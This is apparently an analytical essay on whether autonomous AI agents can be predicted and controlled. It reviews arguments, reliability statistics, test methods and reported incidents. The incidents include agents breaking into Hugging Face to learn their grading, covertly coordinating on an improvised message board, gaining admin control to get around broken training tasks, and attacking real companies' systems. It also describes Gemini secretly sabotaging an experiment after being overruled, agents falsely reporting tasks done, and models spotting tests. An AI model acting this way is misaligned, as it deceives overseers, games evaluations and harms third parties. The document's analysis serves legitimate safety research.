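Bengio and colleagues support premise 5 with the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. The principle is more persuasive when there is an alternative, and most of the paper describes one, called Scientist AI. One part of the system would propose theories to explain observed data. Another would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to explain the world without giving it goals to pursue there. It could help human scientists and also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

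The benefits of agents would then count for less, since people could get some of them more safely, but how much less is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back the results. Its strongest guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite computing power. The online shop also wants its billing code changed, and if the system only explains the code, someone else still has to change it.

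The heads of AI companies now accept much of this argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress because "AI could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, and finds their statements full of contradictions.

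### The reply that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view. They expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, with organisations adopting it cautiously and learning to control it. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. On this view, premise 1 never becomes true in its dangerous form, because people give systems more authority only as those systems prove reliable.

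Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor saw that companies would be tempted to hand over ever larger tasks, but thought the risks would be "a natural check against ceding too much control". Something like this may be happening, since Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit autonomy. However, that article came after weeks of public reports about what agents had already done.

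Those events are the main difficulty for the view. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet while the company was evaluating them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded. The agents had not earned this access through a record of reliable work, and no customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing. This concession is substantial because their answer to premise 1 depended on organisations being careful about access. They maintain that the incidents also support part of their view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm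 and bad at hiding what they had done.

The self-driving comparison is weaker for harms that are hard to notice or attribute. People see a car crash and know whose car it was. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, and where market pressure has arguably done little for safety. An agent that overcharges every customer by a cent is closer to the social media case. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may still be unlike earlier technologies. Likewise, if an agent gains authority gradually, its good record on small jobs is evidence about large ones only if it behaves similarly on both. Bengio and colleagues give reasons why it might not.

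Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true level may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further observations settled the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out speculative risks and then give them low priority. The asteroid example suggests that this objection is right, because a 2% chance of impact was an excellent reason to keep observing the asteroid even though the true risk might have been zero.

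### Permissions and recovery instead of understanding

A more practical objection is that although people don't understand agents well, they don't need to. A homeowner doesn't need to predict what a plumber will do in the study if the study is locked. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends several such measures from computer security and engineering: giving agents only the access their task requires, making systems fail into a safe state and stop automatically when they cross a set limit, and ensuring that people can reverse whatever an agent changes. The essay is sceptical of having a person approve every action, because the person either ends up approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor who skips the approval.

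In the inequality above, these measures reduce L, raise c and leave q unchanged. They work very well for the invoice agent. The developer can give it a copy of the billing code, withhold the customer database and the email account, and review its changes in the morning before any reach a customer. The developer doesn't need a theory of neural networks to do this. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of this kind would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that an extra dollar now does more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them.

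The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the wider case for recovery. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, and got better at distributing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. The essay is mostly about people who misuse AI, but a hospital restores its records the same way whether a person or an AI system damaged them. The essay also acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that governments have done little about it. Some of the recovery capacity that would make premise 4 false is therefore still only planned.

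Recovery also requires someone to notice the damage in time. If the shop keeps its backups for 30 days but takes 40 days to discover that the agent has been corrupting its accounts, every remaining backup contains errors. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

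Permissions have a related weakness because someone has to foresee what they allow in combination. An agent that can read invoices and open web pages can send a customer's details to a stranger by putting them in the address of a page it visits, even though each permission seems safe on its own. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this sort of combination. General-purpose tools make these risks even harder to foresee.

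I would state the objection more narrowly than its supporters do. Limiting an agent's permissions lets people rely on understanding its surroundings instead of the model itself, and the surroundings are usually much easier to understand. This works well when the job fits inside tight limits, but less well when the agent has to write to strangers or spend money. Kapoor and Narayanan expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

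### Whether unpredictable errors are mostly harmless

Most mistakes agents make are mundane, such as looking for a file in the wrong folder or writing a command that doesn't run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. They mention a well-known program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one spot and hitting the same targets for points, which harmed nobody but meant it never finished the race.

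This is better understood as a claim that q is small than as a refutation of premise 3, which says only that some unforeseen behaviour is harmful. A small rate can still produce many cases when people run agents on a large scale. If one run in 100,000 does serious harm, ten million runs will include about a hundred that do.

There is also reason to expect an agent's errors to be worse than random ones. A random slip in a program usually crashes it, and the developer sees the crash, but reinforcement learning can reward an agent for getting past a check. Developers also fix the failures they notice, so those that remain in a trusted agent will tend to be the ones that don't look like failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better grade, much as the boat was, but they also had a network connection, which let them reach outside systems.

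Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra reach a similar conclusion to the objectors on philosophical grounds. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun and cannot judge whether it makes sense. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an absurd order, so they see a contradiction in the idea of an all-powerful general intelligence that causes ruin by following an order literally. They take the recent incidents as signs of how limited today's models still are.

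Archer and Suhendra may be right about what the incidents reveal, but the argument for concern does not require a hostile machine. An agent's inability to notice that its plan has become absurd seems a good reason to believe premise 3, and they agree that such systems pose risks. The supposed contradiction is also doubtful, because knowing what somebody intended is different from caring about it. A tax adviser may know what a law was meant to achieve and still look for the loophole. Archer and Suhendra's view can be tested, though. If greater generality brings the ability to question a bad plan, harm per run should fall as agents become more capable, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect it to rise.

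### Measurements that would bear on each premise

Both sides have reason to want better measurements. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a study of agent reliability with Rabanser and colleagues. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the study suggests that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. The table gives at least one measurement for each premise.

| Premise | Measurement | Result that would support it | Result that would undermine it |
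|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority without approval | Share of consequential actions that a person really reviews | Many actions skip review, or reviewers approve harmful commands planted as a check | Reviewers see nearly all such actions and stop nearly all the planted commands |
| 2. Poor prediction | Forecasts of behaviour registered before deployment | Forecasts do no better than assuming the new model will act like the old one | Forecasts hold up over several releases, including for rare behaviour |
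| 2. Poor prediction | Blind audits of models with planted flaws | Auditors miss many flaws, or also "find" them in clean models | Auditors find nearly all the flaws and raise few false alarms |
| 3. Harmful surprises | Severity of a random sample of unforeseen actions | A few very costly cases, and more of them as access widens | Losses stay small even when agents have wide access |
| 4. Late or no correction | Detection rate on naturally occurring misconduct | Monitors miss a large share of serious cases | Monitors catch nearly all of them, including ones the agent tried to hide |
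| 4. Late or no correction | Time from the action to its discovery | Often longer than the time in which someone could reverse the damage | Nearly always shorter |
| 5. Risk outweighs benefit | Harm per million runs as autonomy rises, set against the extra work done | Harm grows faster than the benefit | Harm stays flat, or grows more slowly than the benefit |

Suppose the shop is about to switch its agent to a new model. The developer registers a forecast of how many of the next 10,000 runs will delete a file outside the project, alter a test or contact an unapproved address. Someone else keeps the forecast and counts the results, so that nobody can quietly change the prediction afterwards. The forecast should also have an entry for any other serious behaviour. If most of the problems fall under that entry, accurate forecasts for the listed behaviours provide little reassurance.

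In a blind audit, one team trains hidden flaws into some models and leaves others clean, and the auditors don't know which are which. The clean models are essential because they reveal false alarms. Without them, an auditor who suspected every model would appear to succeed. But auditors who find a deliberately planted flaw might still miss one that arose by accident in training, so a good result is weaker evidence about ordinary models than about models with planted flaws.

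Measuring detection on misconduct that nobody planted is harder still, because nobody knows how much there was to find. One way to estimate the total is a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two reviewers independently search the same transcripts. One finds 12 serious cases and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's cases, so the second reviewer's 10 cases are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 30. Together the reviewers found 18, so about 12 remain. The method assumes that the cases one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Two monitors built on similar models may well miss the same cases, which would make the estimate too low.

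A company can only time the incidents it has discovered, so its average discovery time leaves out the slowest cases and looks too short. If it finds 20 incidents in a median of two days and never finds another 30, it will still report a median of two days. Staff can avoid this bias by planting harmless incidents at known times and recording how many are still undiscovered after a month.

Harm per million runs looks like the most decisive measure, but it would be hard to obtain. People choose how much autonomy to give, and they may give more on easy jobs or to agents they already trust, so a simple comparison could mislead in either direction. To avoid this, a developer would have to assign the level of autonomy at random. If serious harm occurred 5 times per million runs under close supervision and 10 times under loose supervision, a standard trial would need about 4.7 million runs in each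 group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, so only the largest developers could run such a trial. Even they could not measure the rates of the rarest and worst outcomes.

### Why a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence

People often argue that if agents were dangerous, we would have heard about it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely we would have been to hear.

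Suppose a company has completed 10,000 agent runs and reported no serious incidents. If it detects and reports every incident, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. If it detects only 10% of serious incidents and reports half of those, the public hears of one in twenty, so the upper limit is twenty times as high, or about 60 in 10,000.

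Someone might begin by thinking an agent is equally likely to be harmless or to do serious harm once in 1,000 runs. Over 10,000 runs, they would expect ten incidents if the agent is harmful. If every incident were detected and reported, the chance of hearing about none of them would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so an absence of reports would be almost conclusive evidence that the agent is harmless. If only one in twenty incidents reached the public, that chance would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and an absence of reports should raise this person's confidence that the agent is harmless only from 50% to 62%.

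Detection and reporting are both weak for AI agents. Detection is likely to be worst for behaviour that an agent conceals, which matters most to the argument. Reporting depends on journalists and on companies that have reasons to keep quiet. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains only incidents that became news.

Because incidents may be disclosed months later, a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May. The company disclosed this at the end of July, and a fuller picture emerged only in August. According to Millar, Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.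 Neither incident was on the public record in June.

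## Why long-running agents are harder to predict

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error each time it acts. Over 20 actions, the chance of at least one is about 0.2%. Over 2,000 actions, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000, or about 18%, and at around 6,900 actions it reaches 50%. One of the Claude runs described below contained more than 2,000 actions.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and neither is likely. Errors tend to cluster because one misreading of the task can spoil dozens of later actions. If serious errors came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, only about 2% of 2,000-action runs would contain any, but those runs would usually contain ten each. The rate can also change during a run. If it tripled halfway through, the chance of at least one serious error would rise from 18% to 33%. A developer who extrapolates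 from short runs could therefore misjudge both how often long runs go wrong and how serious the failures are.

### The half-life model and later evidence

Most data on how errors accumulate concern success rates, because failure at a task is easier to measure than harm. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, as in METR's time horizons. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

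Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes. His model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. People did better on long tasks than the model would predict. They completed about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

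In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a success rate of exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length, s sets the scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

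The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is ten hours, a k of 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on 20-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but cuts the length of task the agent can do with 99% reliability from about nine minutes to half a minute. METR's curve fits the same data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon some 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord considers these horizons deeply uncertain. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already reported that there was too little data to measure horizons at success rates such as 95%. Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a live database needs to know its horizon at much higher success rates.

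It is also unclear whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves alone cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, if an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, it completes about 36% of eight-hour tasks, nearly all of them the easier kind. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 13% of 16-hour tasks (the square of 36%), but it completes 25%. The agent therefore appears to become more dependable as it works, although its failure rate is constant within every task.

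Running each task several times helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. When Zhao made this separation in METR's data, the estimates for most of the strongest models suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. This result disappeared from the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human completion times. It also depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one, but Zhao's experiments show that they can be harder.

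### Errors and context that carry forward

Everything an agent does becomes part of what it works from next. If the invoice agent misreads the shop's rounding rule and writes the wrong rule into a comment, it may read that comment three hours later and change ten more files to match. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* gives the example of an agent that fails to find an old email and writes a script to search for it. The script needs missing software, and installing that software creates a conflict, so the agent changes another part of the system. It might eventually decide to reinstall everything. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but the person who asked for the email would not have approved reinstalling everything.

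Developers recognise this problem. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 people at IBM who build agents for customers or staff. Nineteen described agents making inaccuracy worse as errors compounded over many turns. One said the company's security team had caught their IT agent "trying to find and delete root folder". Another set a minimum accuracy of 80%, below which they thought the agent would do more harm than good. The interviews record developers' concerns at one company and do not measure how often errors compound.

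A step can also become harder just because it is part of a longer task, even if the agent has made no mistake. Zhao had the open model Qwen3-8B do chains of simple arithmetic, multiplying each result by one number from a list and adding another. Each of 100 problems came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the gap seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, also scored 32 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

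When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long arithmetic puzzle as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This suggests that breaking up long work can help if someone verifies the result at each break. Arithmetic puzzles are very different from agent work, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large there. But the result is a reason to doubt that an agent that handles a step well in a short test will handle it equally well late in a long task.

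Context compaction replaces what the model has to read with a shorter summary, which usually nobody checks. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have been offline. Its researchers paused the run of one model, Claude Mythos 5, at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. Compaction seems to have changed how the model described its situation.

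### Memory that outlasts the task

Lasting memory extends these effects across tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI assistant. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with permanent storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to make them fail.

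The agents kept their instructions, personality and memories in text files, most of which the software fed back into the model on every turn. They could edit all of these files, including their instructions. An agent that its owner tests on Monday may therefore behave differently by Friday, even though the model is the same and the owner has changed nothing.

Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and ran destructive commands. Some got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. One agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that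 it had not. If an agent saves a false report like this to memory, it may later treat it as fact.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it doesn't show how often they happen, because the participants were looking for them. It provides less evidence about long unsupervised work than how long it ran would suggest. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the software's scheduling features often failed. The agents rarely planned work for themselves and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act on their own.

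### Commitment to a course of action

A model that has begun a course of action seems more likely to continue it. Anthropic tested this by resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees. The researchers chose points near Claude Mythos 5's harmful actions, inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and counted how often the model stopped.

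| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. The experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. The reminder may have less influence as newer text accumulates, or the model may treat having continued so far as a sign that continuing is allowed. These were also replays of runs that had already gone wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. Even so, the reminder was clear and the model could still read it. A developer who writes a restriction at the start of an overnight run is relying on the agent to follow it hundreds of turns later, so a test that checks compliance right after the instruction would be misleading.

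### Tasks that cannot be done

Agents are particularly hard to predict when there is no legitimate way to finish a task. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents had to find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's developers thought some of those might be impossible. The agents improvised a message board inside a system for distributing software packages and used it to share requests and findings. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

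Agents given more reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of text to think with, were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Part of the result may arise simply because an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board, even if it is no more inclined to look for it. Under either explanation, a longer run carries more total risk for the owner. Whether splitting the same amount of work into short runs would help depends on which explanation is right.

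Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the activity to be persistent. It found that some of its training tasks were broken, and that the model sometimes earned a reward by getting around the obstacle. In one broken task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Such probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the model.

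Giving agents a way to end a task can greatly change what they do. Anthropic replayed a run in which an internal research model's target machine had shut down partway through an exercise. In the replays, researchers told the model it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown in every replay. At a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet it had reached was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task, but the exit command didn't work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

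The software around the model also affects how an agent behaves. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and standing instructions from its commercial products. This is encouraging for customers, but a forecast for one setup may be badly wrong for another. Over a long run, conditions can also change without anyone intending it, for example when a server goes down or a password expires.

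### Contact with other agents

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to find something another agent left behind. OpenAI found that agents in training would write notes into shared systems, often as an external memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began communicating through the same system. OpenAI thinks this habit generalised from training in which agents had an official collaboration tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

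Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents passing on libellous claims. Contact between agents can also help, as when agents coordinated over a suspicious request in one of the study's failed attacks. A developer who tests agents one at a time won't see either effect. If a hundred agents share a storage system, what one agent does may depend on a note left by another, so the developer would have to predict the behaviour of the whole group.

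### Whether failures are random or consistent

Failures on long tasks could follow a pattern that people might learn, or they could differ every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time it sees a question, and partly variance if its answers change between attempts. The researchers call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It is a proportion, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes overall.

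The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were still clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

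Length may be partly a symptom of incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong will probably keep reasoning for longer. In support of this, incoherence fell slightly when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget. An unusually long run might therefore be a useful warning sign even if the length itself does no harm.

The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. OpenAI's agents only partly fit this description. Their methods varied widely, but many pursued the same unintended aim of getting the answers without solving the problems. The models in the study were also older, and most of the tasks were far shorter than an overnight run. Where failures are random, combining many attempts makes the answers more consistent, but an agent gets only one attempt at an irreversible action.

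Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its owner knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36. They also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order, since two runs can reach the same result through actions with very different risks. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more.

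Some of this variability comes with flexibility. A developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent could handle more kinds of question, but its behaviour was harder to reproduce. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of a run as well as its result.

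### When longer work corrects errors

More time also gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent set up a complete email service by researching providers, finding that some of its assumptions were wrong, and working through fixes over several hours. With only ten attempts, it would probably have failed.

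This kind of correction requires some sign that something is wrong. METR's researchers noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. The invoice agent will probably fix a line that makes the tests fail, and more time will help it do so. If it introduces an error that no test covers, more time mostly lets it build further work on top of the error.

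Agents can also correct their course by stopping. The internal research model that Anthropic studied eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 14%. If the original model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, and within 400 about 90% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

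## What testing before release can predict

Developers test AI models for bad behaviour before release. They can run thousands of tests, but a popular agent may then run millions of times a day, on jobs that no tester thought of. How well a clean set of results predicts behaviour after release depends on how many tests there were and how closely they resembled real use.

### How tests and automated audits work

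A behavioural test puts a model in a situation, records what it does and grades the result. To find out whether the invoice agent cheats, a developer could give it a copy of the shop's code in which a test fails because of a bug the agent can't fix, then check whether it deleted that test. A short program can do this check, but judging whether an agent misled its user takes a person, or another model with written instructions. Repeating the behavioural test many times gives an estimate of how often the agent cheats in that situation.

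Tests like this cover only behaviour that somebody thought to look for. Automated audits search more widely. One model, the auditor, starts from a description of a scenario. It plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls, so no real files or companies are at risk. The auditor can change its approach during the run. Another model then reads the transcript and classifies what happened.

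In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, to look for serious failures in models from six companies, using fictional scenarios. In these scenarios, models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

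In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent on a project and had objected to the next experiment. The project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights. The agent then replaced a key data file with zeros, so a three-hour training run finished normally but had none of its intended effect. It reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 test runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although several often interfered and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and told the team in 13 of its 20 runs.

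A model's behaviour can also vary so much within one scenario that a single run is a poor guide to the others. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a start-up that was closing down to send investors a figure the company's lawyer had not approved. It then removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from the records, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the figure at all. In a third, it sent the figure, then warned the lawyer and the investors without telling the founder.

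Audits of this kind are good evidence that a model can do something but poor evidence of how often it will do it. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low score may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it fail. The samples are also small, so a result of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

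### The rule of three

Ten models in the sabotage scenario had clean records over 20 runs each. To see how much that proves, suppose a model fails in a share p of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

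The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 clean runs it gives a limit of 15% (the exact figure is 14%), so any one of those ten models might still secretly sabotage the experiment about one time in seven.

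After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers start a million runs a day, that limit allows 300 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and these tests can't show which is right. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure. If each run lasted eight hours, that would be about 2,700 years of agent work, though many agents could do it in parallel.

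Even these limits assume that the runs are independent. A developer who runs 100 tasks 100 times each has 10,000 results, but if failure depends mostly on the task, they provide little more evidence than 100 runs would, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The rule also limits only the average failure rate. An average of 300 failures a day could mean none for most of the year and about 110,000 on the one day when a widely used service goes down and agents everywhere can't finish their work.

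### When the tests differ from the work

The rule also assumes that the test runs are representative of real ones, which is harder to arrange. Suppose 1% of an agent's real jobs are impossible, and the agent does something harmful only in 5% of those. A million runs a day would include about 500 harmful ones. If the developer tests only on jobs that can be done, every test run will be clean, even if there are ten million of them. With the same mix of jobs as in real use, 10,000 test runs would include about 100 impossible jobs and about five failures.

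Nobody knows all the situations that testing would need to cover. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures will inevitably appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real use. A rare trigger, such as a particular combination of tools and an expired password, may never come up in testing.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Customers write their own instructions for agents, so a developer's tests can cover only a few of the wordings in use.

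The software around the model can matter just as much. In OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments, the company's commercial setup could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its level under the generic instructions used to test research models.

This suggests that tests of the bare model overstate the risk to customers. But a developer that tests the finished product, then runs the same model in its own research with lighter instructions, might face more than a hundred times the risk it measured. A percentage of a baseline also doesn't give the actual rate. If the baseline were 20%, for example, a fall to 0.2% would still mean 2,000 attacks in a million runs of that kind.

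### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, can make test results misleading even when the tasks are well chosen. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better in tests than it would after release because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called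 solution.py. Many of the real conversations they misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

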